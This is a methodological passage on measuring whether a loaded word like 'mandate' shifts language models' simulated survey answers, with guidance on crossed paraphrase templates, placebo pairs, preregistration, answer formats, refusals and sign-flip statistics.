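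| C | Would you support or oppose it if a state law set a mandate for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? | Would you support or oppose it if a state law set a requirement for hospital staff to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? |
| D | Thinking about hospital staff, do you support or oppose a state law that sets a mandate for them to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? | Thinking about hospital staff, do you support or oppose a state law that sets a requirement for them to get a yearly flu vaccine, with a $50 fine for refusing? |

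Each row is a matched pair. Comparing the answers within a column shows how much they vary with the phrasing while the key word stays the same. The personas, the answer options and their order should be identical in all eight questions.

The grid also needs a placebo pair, two words with no expected political or emotional difference, such as "yearly" and "annual". The tester copies the four "requirement" questions and changes "a yearly flu vaccine" to "an annual flu vaccine", which brings the total to twelve questions. If "mandate" lowers support by 5 points and "annual" also moves it by 5, the first result is not evidence that "mandate" has a special effect. Ideally the placebo would replace the key word itself, but "rule", "order" and "obligation" all have some tone of their own.

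Degli Esposti (2026), in *Calibrating the Instrument*, tested messages on 120 simulated residents of a fictional Italian town. Most of the messages were about the town's water network, but a placebo announced a neighbourhood festival. The placebo had almost no effect on trust in the town's management of the water, which differed by less than 0.06 points on a ten-point scale from trust with no message.

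However, he let a placebo pass if the difference was less than 0.5 points. The most positive message about the water network raised trust by only 0.20 to 0.35 points compared with no message, so it would have passed as a placebo too. Likewise, if a tester is looking for a 5-point effect of "mandate", a shift in support of less than 10 points doesn't show that the placebo is harmless.

### What goes wrong when only some paraphrases say "mandate"

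The most common mistake is to collect a set of paraphrases and then compare those that say "mandate" with those that say "requirement". This can easily happen when a language model writes the paraphrases, since it may replace the key word along with everything else. Any difference between the two groups then combines the effects of the key word and the wording around it.

Suppose that "mandate" really lowers support by 3 points in every template, and that the crossed design would give these percentages:

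| Template | "Requirement" | "Mandate" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57 |
| B | 66 | 63 |
| C | 52 | 49 |
| D | 58 | 55 |

Suppose a tester uses "requirement" only in A and B, where it averages 63 percent, and "mandate" only in C and D, where it averages 52. "Mandate" then seems to lower the average by 11 points. If the tester swaps the words, "mandate" averages 60 percent in A and B and "requirement" averages 55 in C and D, so "mandate" seems to raise the same model's average by 5 points.

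The crossed design avoids this by comparing the words within each template. If template $i$ has its own level of support $t_i$, and "mandate" shifts support by $w$, then

$$y_{i,\text{mandate}} - y_{i,\text{requirement}} = (t_i + w) - t_i = w$$

and the template's level drops out. In the uncrossed version, the tester has four percentages from which to work out five unknowns, the levels of the four templates and the effect of the word. More answers per question would make the four percentages more precise and leave the problem exactly where it was. Using dozens of paraphrases and assigning the words to them at random would help, because the differences between sentences would tend to average out, but crossing is cheaper.

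Published designs have milder forms of the same problem. The two Ukraine questions in *Framing the Narrative* differ in two labels, one of which changes from "the Ukrainian government" to "the Kiev regime", so comparing the answers can't show which label mattered. Elkins and Chun added a goal and a condition as well as a "not" in some longer versions of their dilemmas, and they declined to attribute the effects of those versions to negation.

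*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which tests when AI shopping agents buy without asking, uses five instructions ranging from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match", along with 24 paraphrases and 8 placebo edits, such as reordering clauses. The three sets are separate, so the paraphrases and edits show only how much behaviour varies with wording at one level of permission. A crossed design would be needed to show whether moving from cautious to permissive instructions has the same effect in every paraphrase.

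### Fix the words and the direction before seeing any answers

A tester who chooses which words to call steering terms after seeing the answers can often find one by chance. Suppose that none of ten word pairs has any real effect, and that each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. Reporting only the pair that produced the false alarm would make noise look like a finding.

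The test also needs an advance prediction of whether a word will raise or lower support, so that the results can contradict the prediction. Without one, either result has a plausible explanation. "Mandate" could lower support because it sounds coercive, or raise it because it sounds official and decisive.

Degli Esposti, for example, predicted a weakly positive effect from a message announcing that the town was considering improvements to the water network but had no timetable yet. At the lowest temperature, the message reduced trust by 0.51 points, while trust barely changed without a message. He concluded that the text sounded vague and passive, moved it to the negative side of his expected order, and wrote a new weakly positive message.

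The rank correlation between the expected and observed orders, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.60 to 1.00. Part of that improvement is automatic, because he had moved the message to the position it already held in the results. The new message is better evidence, and it did score higher than no message at each of the three temperatures, though only by 0.08 to 0.15 points. He reports both orders, so readers can see that the original prediction failed.

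Researchers can also adjust the list of acceptable wordings after seeing the results. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) guards against this by setting its exclusions before any model results, which left 89 of 108 pairs of original and paraphrased questions. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) goes further in a check on how models respond to different ways of saying that a person has no preference. Before scoring, it fixed the wordings, the threshold for a meaningful change and four possible outcomes, and it ruled out searching for more wordings.

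For the flu-vaccine test, a short dated statement is enough, preferably on a public registry such as OSF, where Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered their predictions:

> We will compare "mandate" with "requirement" in templates A to D. We expect average support across the four templates to be lower with "mandate" because the word suggests government compulsion. We expect no difference between "yearly" and "annual". We will drop a template only if human readers who have not seen any answers say that it changes the policy being asked about.

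The tester can try "rule" or "obligation" later if the results give a reason to. Those comparisons should be reported under a separate heading as exploratory, and a promising one needs a new prediction and new answers from the model.

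## Write the paraphrases and run the test

Templates A to D are very similar sentences, and a real test needs more variety. A dozen templates is a reasonable starting point, although the right number depends on how much the model's answers vary from one template to another.

### Draft the templates and have people read them

Writing a dozen templates by hand takes perhaps an hour. A language model is faster, but many of its paraphrases will be unusable. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (*Say It Another Way*, 2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of paraphrase, and people then checked 4,452 of the results. When asked to switch a sentence between active and passive voice, GPT-4o produced a valid paraphrase only about 33 percent of the time, and DeepSeek about 39 percent. Most of the errors were failures to follow the instructions, such as swapping in synonyms nobody had asked for.

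Their prompts told the model not to change any words in brackets, and the same trick protects the gap in a template:

> Rewrite this survey question in five different ways. Leave [KEYWORD] exactly as it is. Keep the state law, the hospital staff, the yearly flu vaccine and the $50 fine. Do not add reasons, and do not answer the question.

The model isn't given "mandate" or "requirement", so it can't fit the sentence to either word. Asking for more versions than the test needs also makes sense. Only 62 percent of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases were valid, but 98 percent of the original sentences got at least one valid paraphrase.

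Software can't yet check paraphrases alone. People had judged only 43 percent of the changes in grammatical voice that Chataigner and colleagues' automatic filter accepted to be valid, and 67 percent of the synonym changes it accepted.

Two or three people from outside the project should therefore read each template next to the original, with the key word blanked out. If they think a sensible person could support the law in one version and oppose it in the other, the tester should rewrite or drop the template. This has to happen before anyone sees the model's answers, and the tester should report how many templates failed. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), for instance, a model rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 remained for the comparison. Four models showed no reliable shift in their choices, but that result covers only the accepted rewrites.

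### Use more than one author

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) shows the risk of relying on one phrasing. In the study, a simulated user contradicted a model's correct answer to a factual question, and the researchers recorded whether the model adopted the user's false answer. Two authors each wrote six new versions of the contradiction, and they finalized all twelve before any model responded. Three small models then received the twelve versions and the original wording on the same 100 questions. The analysis counted only the questions that a model had first answered correctly when asked in two different phrasings.

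| Model | Questions counted | Average change in false answers, new versions minus original (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 36 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 23 | −29.0 |

The original wording was unusually persuasive. A tester who used only that wording would have concluded that these models were much more likely to give false answers than they were under most of the alternatives. The alternatives also varied in their effect. For Qwen, the most effective one produced 8.3 points more false answers than the original, and the least effective one produced 22.2 points fewer.

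This is good evidence against using a single template, but weaker evidence that a second author is needed. Both authors' versions lowered the rate for every model, so either set of six would have shown that the original was an outlier. The study also pressured models on factual questions, and opinion questions may be more or less sensitive to phrasing.

It helps to have two people write the templates because each writer repeats habits, such as opening with "Suppose" or writing long sentences. They should work from the same list of facts without seeing each other's drafts. The tester can then calculate the effect of the word for each writer's templates. If "mandate" lowers support by 6 points in one writer's set and not at all in the other's, something in the first writer's sentences probably contributes to the drop.

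After the readers approve the templates, the tester saves all the questions in one file and attaches that file to the registered prediction. Twelve templates make 36 questions: twelve with "mandate", twelve with "requirement", and twelve with both "requirement" and "annual" for the placebo pair.

### Keep the answer options the same

Each request also contains a persona and a list of answers, and changing either can shift the results as much as a loaded word can.

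The answer format strongly affects a model's answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) describes a girl who finds a maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing it. When asked who is bad at maths, the model Gemma 3 12B chose "Undetermined" from a list of options. On a five-point scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy was bad at maths, but when it could answer freely, it wrote "The boy."

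Another problem with agree/disagree scales is that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore repeated their tests of loaded terms with free-text answers. The flu-vaccine test can avoid the problem by offering "support", "oppose" and "not sure" as answers. Checking whether the result holds in another format requires rerunning the whole test in that format, with both key words.

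Many testers ask for the answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read easily. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) did this, sending a separate prompt for each person and asking for a short explanation followed by the number of the chosen option. But *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that merely requesting structured output narrows the range of answers, so a test shouldn't switch between JSON and plain text partway through.

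The labels on answer options can also change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave Llama 2 7B dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed its decisions, though it is an old, small model. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight models on 1,235 opinion questions and found that versions trained to follow instructions varied about half as much as those without that training. When the options came in random order, the trained versions were more consistent without labels, so plain words without labels are a sensible choice for the flu-vaccine question.

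The order of the options needs balancing. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for simulated respondents and found that the average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point scale. Those models favoured later options, whereas Kandlinger and colleagues' untrained models favoured earlier ones, so a tester can't correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

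*Beyond Marginal Distributions* dealt with this problem by reversing the scale for half of the answers to each question. For the flu-vaccine question, half of the requests for each persona and wording should list "support" first, and half should list "oppose" first. An exact split is better than a random shuffle. Suppose support is 20 points higher when it is listed second, and by chance it is listed second in 55 percent of the "requirement" requests but only 45 percent of the "mandate" requests. The order alone would then make "mandate" look 2 points less popular than "requirement".

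### Keep the personas the same

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of persona prompt, which might present the same person as "a Hispanic woman", "a person of gender female" or "Ms. Garcia". A name only hints at ethnicity, so a model given the name may play a somewhat different person.

The best source for the facts is real survey respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built each description from 31 recorded facts about the respondent, with no text written by a model. A model writing the description might invent a consistent character whose answers are easier to predict than a real person's.

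Even the order of the facts can change the answers. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo play 200 survey respondents and shuffled the facts about them 100 times, leaving the facts and their wording alone. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Lowest support | Highest support | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion only for rape, incest or the mother's life | 21.2% | 41.1% | 4.0 |
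| Restore the health insurance mandate | 50.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| Increase border patrols | 32.1% | 38.1% | 1.3 |

The extremes make the problem look worse than it usually is, because they are the two most different results out of 100. For the insurance mandate, two randomly chosen orders would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. Some of that difference may be randomness in the answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. But 3 points is a plausible size for the effect of "mandate", so a tester who reordered the facts between the two wordings could easily mistake the effect of the order for the effect of the word.

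Each persona should have exactly the same text with both key words, so that a difference in the persona's wording isn't mistaken for an effect of the key word. The key word's effect may still depend on the order of the facts in the persona. To check this, a tester can write each persona in two or three orders and use every order with both words.

### Send the requests

Each request should start a new conversation, and the temperature should stay at 1 throughout.

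Each request also needs repeating. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered seven questions about healthcare decisions many times each. Depending on the question, the typical model gave its most common answer in 63 to 84 percent of trials, so a single trial would have produced a different answer 16 to 37 percent of the time.

With 36 questions, 200 personas, two option orders and two repeats of each, the test takes 28,800 requests per model. Shor and colleagues measured a median of 1.1 seconds per answer for Llama 3.1 8B on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, a home computer would finish the test in about nine hours.

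The tester should mix the "requirement" and "mandate" requests. If all the "requirement" requests ran on Monday and all the "mandate" requests on Thursday, a change to the model on Wednesday would look like an effect of the wording. Dutta and colleagues point out that companies hosting a model can change its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the hidden formatting around each request. The tester should record the model's full version name, the date, the settings and the complete text of each request and reply. For a downloaded model, a digest (a short code computed from the file) identifies the exact version.

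A test that gives identical results on the same day may still not be reproducible. Dutta and colleagues repeated 276 requests three times each at a temperature of zero and got identical text every time. But when they reran an earlier experiment under a corrected protocol, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 questions correctly, up from 7.

Finally, the test should include several models, preferably from different developers. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the average effect of rewording was more than twice as large for DeepSeek-R1 as for Qwen, so a result from one model may not apply to another. The write-up should give each model's result separately, because a drop in one model and a rise in another could cancel out in an average.

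### Count refusals and unreadable answers separately

A rewording can change the form of a model's reply without changing its opinion. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, rewrote each of 150 requests in five ways and gave them to five compact models at temperature zero. Some requests called for only a label or a single choice, but the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose. About 22 percent of the replies to these reworded requests contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78 percent contained none of the permitted answers.

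Some of those rewordings expanded the request, which is a much bigger change than replacing one word, and larger models may keep to the format better. Swapping "mandate" and "requirement" should therefore lose fewer answers, but losing even a few percent matters when the effect is only 5 points.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury scored the format of each reply separately from the decision in it. Eight models sorted 4,000 news articles into four categories and had to answer in JSON. One paraphrase of the instructions cut the share of Qwen2.5-7B's replies with readable JSON from 98.6 to 31.2 percent, although the model still mostly chose the same categories. If the same thing happened in a survey where true support for a law was 60 percent under both wordings, a script that counted unreadable replies as not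 supporting the law would report 59 percent support for one wording and 19 percent for the other.

The scoring script can also be at fault. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), one model answered "ancient", a valid option, to all 200 questions in a set, but the first version of the scoring program recorded errors and a score of zero. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that scoring problems can explain much of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording. When they scored Gemma 2 on a science test by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second model scored the written answers instead.

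Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of answers from six tests as right or wrong, and only 73 percent of the questions got the same mark with all twelve templates.

Researchers can accept replies that exactly match an option and send the rest to a person or a second model to classify. This is safer than searching each reply for the word "support", because "I can't support this law" also contains it. The person or model should see the reply with "mandate" or "requirement" blanked out, so that the word can't influence the classification. A person should also check a sample of the second model's decisions.

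The results should then show every kind of reply for each key word, as in this invented example:

| Reply | "Requirement" | "Mandate" |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 580 | 500 |
| Oppose | 340 | 360 |
| Not sure | 50 | 40 |
| Refused to answer | 10 | 80 |
| Unreadable | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Support is 8 points lower for the "mandate" as a share of all replies, but only about 4 points lower as a share of usable replies (55.6 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for the "requirement"). Much of the apparent loss of support comes from the extra refusals.

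Leaving out the unusable replies assumes that they would have split like the others, which may be false. The tester can check how much this matters by trying the extremes. If every unusable "mandate" reply had been "support" and every unusable "requirement" reply had not, the "mandate" would have been 2 points more popular than the "requirement". In the opposite case, it would have been 11 points less popular. So this example doesn't show whether "mandate" raises or lowers support, but it shows that the word makes the model refuse more often, which is worth reporting separately.

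Unusable replies can also mean that the answers to the two wordings come from different sets of personas. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) notes that the number of personas it kept could differ between models because some replies were unreadable. If the model refuses "mandate" questions mainly when it plays Republicans, the remaining "mandate" answers come disproportionately from Democrats, and support looks too high. Counting refusals by party would reveal this.

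A tester can repeat a request after a dropped connection, but repeating it after a refusal until the model gives a usable answer hides part of the model's reaction to the word. A tester who retries should use the same limit for both key words and show the first replies in the table.

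## Measure the word effect against the paraphrase spread

Suppose the flu-vaccine test has run with eight templates and 200 personas, and each persona answered every question five times. That gives 1,000 answers per question and 8,000 per key word. These invented results show the share of answers that were "support", in a run with too few unusable replies to matter:

| Template | "Requirement" | "Mandate" | Drop (points) |
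|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 2 | 58% | 47% | 11 |
| 3 | 63% | 61% | 2 |
| 4 | 64% | 55% | 9 |
| 5 | 48% | 49% | −1 |
| 6 | 65% | 58% | 7 |
| 7 | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| 8 | 61% | 54% | 7 |
| Average | 59.5% | 52.5% | 7.0 |

Support was 61 percent with "mandate" in template 3 and 48 percent with "requirement" in template 5. A tester who compared only these two results might conclude that "mandate" raises support by 13 points, although it lowers support in seven of the eight templates.

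### The word effect and the paraphrase spread

Let $y_{j,\text{req}}$ and $y_{j,\text{man}}$ be the two support percentages for template $j$, and let $M$ be the number of templates. The drop in each matched pair, and the word effect, are

$$d_j = y_{j,\text{req}} - y_{j,\text{man}}, \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j$$

Subtracting in this order makes the predicted drop a positive number, so the word effect here is 7.0 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues similarly subtracted the average answer under one side's wording from the average under the other's.

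Drops and rises can cancel out in an average. If "mandate" lowered support by 10 points in half the templates and raised it by 10 in the rest, the average word effect would be zero. Opposite effects on Republican and Democratic personas can cancel out in the same way, which is a reason to calculate the effect for each group as well.

The effect in percentage points also depends on the starting level of support. A drop from 59.5 to 52.5 percent multiplies the odds of support by about 0.75. The same change in odds would lower support for a policy from 90 percent to about 87. A 3-point effect on one policy can therefore reflect as strong a reaction to the word as a 7-point effect on another.

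The simplest measure of the paraphrase spread is the range, the highest percentage for a key word minus the lowest. It is 17 points for "requirement" (65 minus 48) and also 17 for "mandate" (61 minus 44). But the range depends on just two templates and can only grow as the tester adds more, so ranges from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. The standard deviation avoids this problem. For key word $w$, with average support $\bar y_w$, it is

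$$s_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(y_{j,w}-\bar y_w\right)^2}$$

which gives 5.4 points for "requirement" and 5.7 for "mandate".

Some of that spread is random variation in the answers. A percentage based on 1,000 answers has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so the highest and lowest results from eight identical questions could easily differ by 4 points. They would very rarely differ by 17 points, so most of the spread in this example comes from the phrasing.

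### Reversals, gaps and divergences

The reversal rate is the share of matched pairs in which the model changes sides. For a majority threshold of 50 percent, it is

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[(y_{j,\text{req}}-50)(y_{j,\text{man}}-50)<0\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two percentages are on opposite sides of 50 and 0 otherwise. Templates 2 and 7 reverse, so the rate is 2 in 8, or 25 percent. This is easy to explain to a client, but it depends heavily on how close support is to the threshold. If every percentage in the table were 20 points higher, the word effect would still be 7.0 points and the reversal rate would be zero.

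Individual personas can appear to change sides even when the word has no effect. Suppose a persona has a 60 percent chance of answering "support" under either wording, and the tester takes the majority of its five answers to each wording as its position. The persona will appear to change sides 43 percent of the time. A reversal rate for personas therefore needs to be compared with the rate between two batches of identical requests.

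Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated each request five times and recorded how often a model's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale with no change in wording. For multiple-choice questions with loaded terms, this happened with 10.9 percent of prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B and none for Command A. If changing a word reversed 10 percent of answers, random variation could explain the result for Qwen but would be a less likely explanation for Command A.

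The reversal rate also depended on which of three language models scored the free-text answers. For the seven open-weight models, the rate was 7.8 percent with one scorer and 20.5 percent with another. The average effects differed by only about 0.09 points on a five-point scale from those based on the median of the three scores. The word effect is therefore the better main figure to report, with the reversal rate as a supplement.

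Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, used the gap between the best and worst wordings. They told models to keep to a word limit and expressed the limit in several ways, such as "Answer using exactly" or "Do not use more or fewer than" a certain number of words. If $\bar C_f$ is the share of answers that obeyed wording $f$, the gap is

$$G = \max_f \bar C_f - \min_f \bar C_f$$

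Opinion questions have no correct answer, so "best" and "worst" mean the highest and lowest support. Across the 16 questions in the example, support ranges from 44 to 65, a gap of 21 points. The highest figure comes from a "requirement" template and the lowest from a "mandate" template, so the gap doesn't show how much either the word or the phrasing contributed. It is still a useful warning that the choice among these 16 questions could change a headline figure by up to 21 points.

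A gap pooled across several models can differ greatly from the gaps for individual models. For a limit of 8 to 12 words, Zhan and colleagues found a pooled gap of 8.8 points across six models, but the individual gaps ranged from 1.3 to 24.3 points. They also checked whether wording changed the ranking of the models, and found that 24.1 percent of model pairs swapped places with one wording of an exact word limit. Someone using simulated respondents to choose between several policies or slogans could also check whether wording changes how the options rank.

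Another option is to compare the whole distribution of answers. If $Q_k$ is the share choosing option $k$ under "requirement" and $P_k$ is the share choosing it under "mandate", the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two answer distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Unlike the share saying "support", it changes when people move from "oppose" to "not sure". But it doesn't show whether support rose or fell. If everyone else says "oppose", a fall in support from 59.5 to 52.5 percent and a rise from 59.5 to 66.5 percent both give a divergence of about 0.010. It also ignores the order of the options, so moving from "strongly support" to "support" can count as much as moving to "strongly oppose". It becomes infinite if an option that nobody chose under "requirement" gets even one answer under "mandate",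 unless the tester adds a small amount to every count.

Rupprecht and colleagues asked each version of a question 25 times and called a model "fully robust" on it if the KL divergence from the original wording was exactly zero. This standard is very strict for a model whose answers are partly random. If a model has a 60 percent chance of saying "support" under both wordings, two sets of 25 answers will match exactly about one time in nine. The smallest Llama model they tested matched on fewer than 5 percent of questions on average, but smaller models also gave more varied answers to identical requests, so some of that low score probably reflects randomness rather than sensitivity to wording.

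### Eight templates, not 8,000 answers

If we treat all 8,000 answers per word as independent, the 7-point effect has a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5.5 to 8.5 points.

That interval is roughly right for a narrow purpose. If the tester ran the same personas on the same eight templates again, the new word effect would probably be in or near that range. But most testers want to know what "mandate" does in flu-vaccine questions generally, including ones they didn't write. For that purpose the sample consists of eight matched pairs, and the interval should depend on how much the drop varies between them:

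$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt M}$$

The standard deviation of the eight drops, $s_d$, is 4.57 points. The multiplier $t$, which allows for the small number of templates, is 2.36. These give an interval of 3.2 to 10.8 points, two and a half times as wide as the first. It still excludes zero, but a tester could no longer rule out an effect of 4 points.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces this mistake to Clark, who described it in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. If people read twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs, testing more people makes the result more certain for those forty words but not for nouns and verbs in general, because the twenty nouns may just happen to be easy. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation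 produced at least ten times as many false positives as they should have.

The templates aren't a random sample, since nobody draws them from a list of all possible phrasings. The wider interval therefore covers the kind of phrasings these writers tend to produce, and a very different question could fall outside it. But using the narrow interval means assuming that no other phrasing matters, which is much less plausible.

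If a test covers several policies, the tester should also group the results by policy, because templates about flu vaccines probably resemble each other more than they resemble templates about seat belts. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues grouped their questions into ten topics, the standard error of the effect of loaded terms on Command A's multiple-choice answers rose from about 0.13 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale. All 20 effects of loaded terms remained statistically significant, but two of the 20 effects of added premises did not.

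Reusing personas creates the same problem. In another part of that study, about 300,000 answers per model came from only 2,700 user profiles, each paired with up to 116 questions. Accounting for the repeated profiles and questions made the standard errors for political ideology 8 to 19 times larger.

### Flip the signs

A sign-flip test gives a p-value without assuming that the drops follow a bell curve. If the choice of word made no difference, the labels "requirement" and "mandate" would be arbitrary within each matched pair, so Template 1's drop of 8 points could just as easily have been a rise of 8. The tester computes the average for every combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

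Eight pairs have $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations of signs. If all eight differences were drops, they would total 58 points. The actual total is 56, because template 5 rose by 1 point. No other combination gives a total of 56 or more. Reversing every sign in these two combinations gives −56 and −58, so the two-sided p-value is 4/256, or about 0.016.

If the word had no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur about 1.6 percent of the time. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the tester should also report the 7.0-point effect and its interval.

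### Why standard tests raise so many false alarms

Sign-flip tests date from the statistician R. A. Fisher's work in the 1930s. Helm and Priebe adapted them to surveys of simulated shoppers, assigning one sign to each paraphrase, after finding that standard tests performed badly. To measure how often a test gave a false alarm, they split 50 paraphrases of a sentence about buying sneakers into two halves. Both halves described the same product, so any preference a test detected between them was a false alarm. At the usual 5 percent significance level, false alarms should occur about 5 percent of the time.

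The standard tests were wrong more than 80 percent of the time in the worst set-ups. In smaller set-ups with 50 personas, the sign test, a standard test, raised false alarms 31 to 72 percent of the time, excluding a model that always answered "yes". The sign-flip test raised them 2 to 8 percent of the time.

The sign test counts how many personas lean towards each message and treats each persona as a separate piece of evidence. But all the personas read the same paraphrases, so if one half of the paraphrases happens to contain more appealing sentences, most personas lean towards that half. This might look like chance with 10 personas but looks like a clear preference with 50. For Mistral's 14B model, with five paraphrases and five repeats, going from 10 to 50 personas raised the false-alarm rate from 20 to 59 percent.

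Helm and Priebe's statistical model represents this with a shift that a paraphrase gives to every persona. For persona $i$ and paraphrase $j$, the chances of a "yes" to messages A and B are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p^A_{ij}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_i) + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$$\operatorname{logit}(p^B_{ij}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_i) + \beta_1 + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. Here, $p_i$ is the persona's baseline chance of saying "yes", $\beta_1$ is the real difference between the messages, $u_j$ is the shift shared by all personas, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is an extra shift for one persona. The estimated share of the variance due to paraphrasing that was common to all personas ranged from 9 to 48 percent, depending on the model.

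However, these equations don't produce the false alarms. Both versions of a paraphrase get the same $u_j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves only $\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ is zero, each persona is equally likely to say "yes" to either version. Any difference between its two answers is then random and independent of the other personas' differences, so the sign test should work properly, apart from ties.

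The false alarms in the real data came from a different design, in which the two halves of the sneaker sentences weren't matched. Each half had its own shifts, so the shifts didn't cancel. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to comparisons between separate sets of paraphrases, and it probably overstates the risk of false alarms for a test that puts both words in every template.

Matching templates cancels out each template's general level, but a word can still have a larger effect in one template than in another. In the flu-vaccine example, the drops range from −1 to 13 points, a wider spread than random variation in the answers would normally produce. If the phrasing of template 7 makes "mandate" sound especially harsh, it probably does so for many personas at once. Counting personas as separate evidence would then make the result look too certain.

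A mixed-effects model can include this variation directly. It estimates the average effect of the word together with the differences between personas and between templates:

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{support}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + a_i + u_j + v_j x$$

Here $x$ is 1 for "mandate" and 0 for "requirement", $a_i$ is the persona's general leaning, $u_j$ is the template's general level, and $v_j$ is the template's extra reaction to the word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives sample code for this kind of model. The basic version has no $v_j$, but the paper advises adding such terms when the condition varies within an item. That applies to the flu-vaccine test, since each template appears with both words. Leaving out $v_j$ would mean assuming that "mandate" has the same effect in every template, and the interval would again be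 too narrow.

A mixed-effects model uses all the individual answers and can include party or age. With only eight templates, though, its estimate of $v_j$ may be unreliable. The sign-flip test is simpler and is probably enough for a single word pair.

### How many templates are enough

The sign-flip test needs at least six matched pairs. Even if every pair moves in the same direction, that combination and its mirror image are both as extreme as the real result, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

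$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^M}$$

With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so the result can't reach the 0.05 level no matter how large the effect is or how many personas answer. The minimum is about 0.031 with six pairs and about 0.008 with eight.

This contradicts one of Helm and Priebe's theorems, according to which the test's power (its chance of detecting an effect that exists) approaches 1 as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of paraphrases. The proof assumes that an average equal to the full effect is always extreme enough to count as significant. With five pairs it is not, because 6.25 percent of the sign combinations produce an average that large.

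They nevertheless report power of up to 0.67 with five paraphrases, which an exact two-sided test could not achieve. This may be because their procedure draws sign combinations at random instead of listing them all, so a p-value that is really 0.0625 can come out below 0.05 by chance. Listing every combination avoids this and takes little compute, since even 12 templates have only 4,096 combinations.

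Beyond the minimum of six, extra templates usually help more than extra repeats. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the word's true effect across templates, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance from random answers when each question gets $n$ of them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

Adding templates reduces both terms, but adding repeats reduces only the second. In the example, the variance of the eight drops is 20.9, and random variation in the answers accounts for at most about 4.9 of it. Even unlimited repeats would only cut the standard error of the word effect from 1.6 to 1.4 points. Using 16 templates with half as many answers to each question would cut it to about 1.3 points with the same number of requests.

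Helm and Priebe also got higher power by using more paraphrases and fewer repeats. They compared the wording about sneakers with one about boots, using 50 personas and 100 requests per persona for each message. With Qwen-3-32B, power was 0.29 with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats, but 0.90 with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats. Part of this improvement may come from the problem with five pairs. Using more paraphrases also worked better in their simulations, which covered a range of budgets, and the best allocation generally used ten times as many paraphrases as personas.

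That last recommendation suits a tester who only wants to detect a difference. A simulated public still needs enough personas to represent its main groups, and the formula above leaves out differences in how personas react to the word. Adding templates takes human effort as well as computing time, because people have to read each one before it goes into the test.

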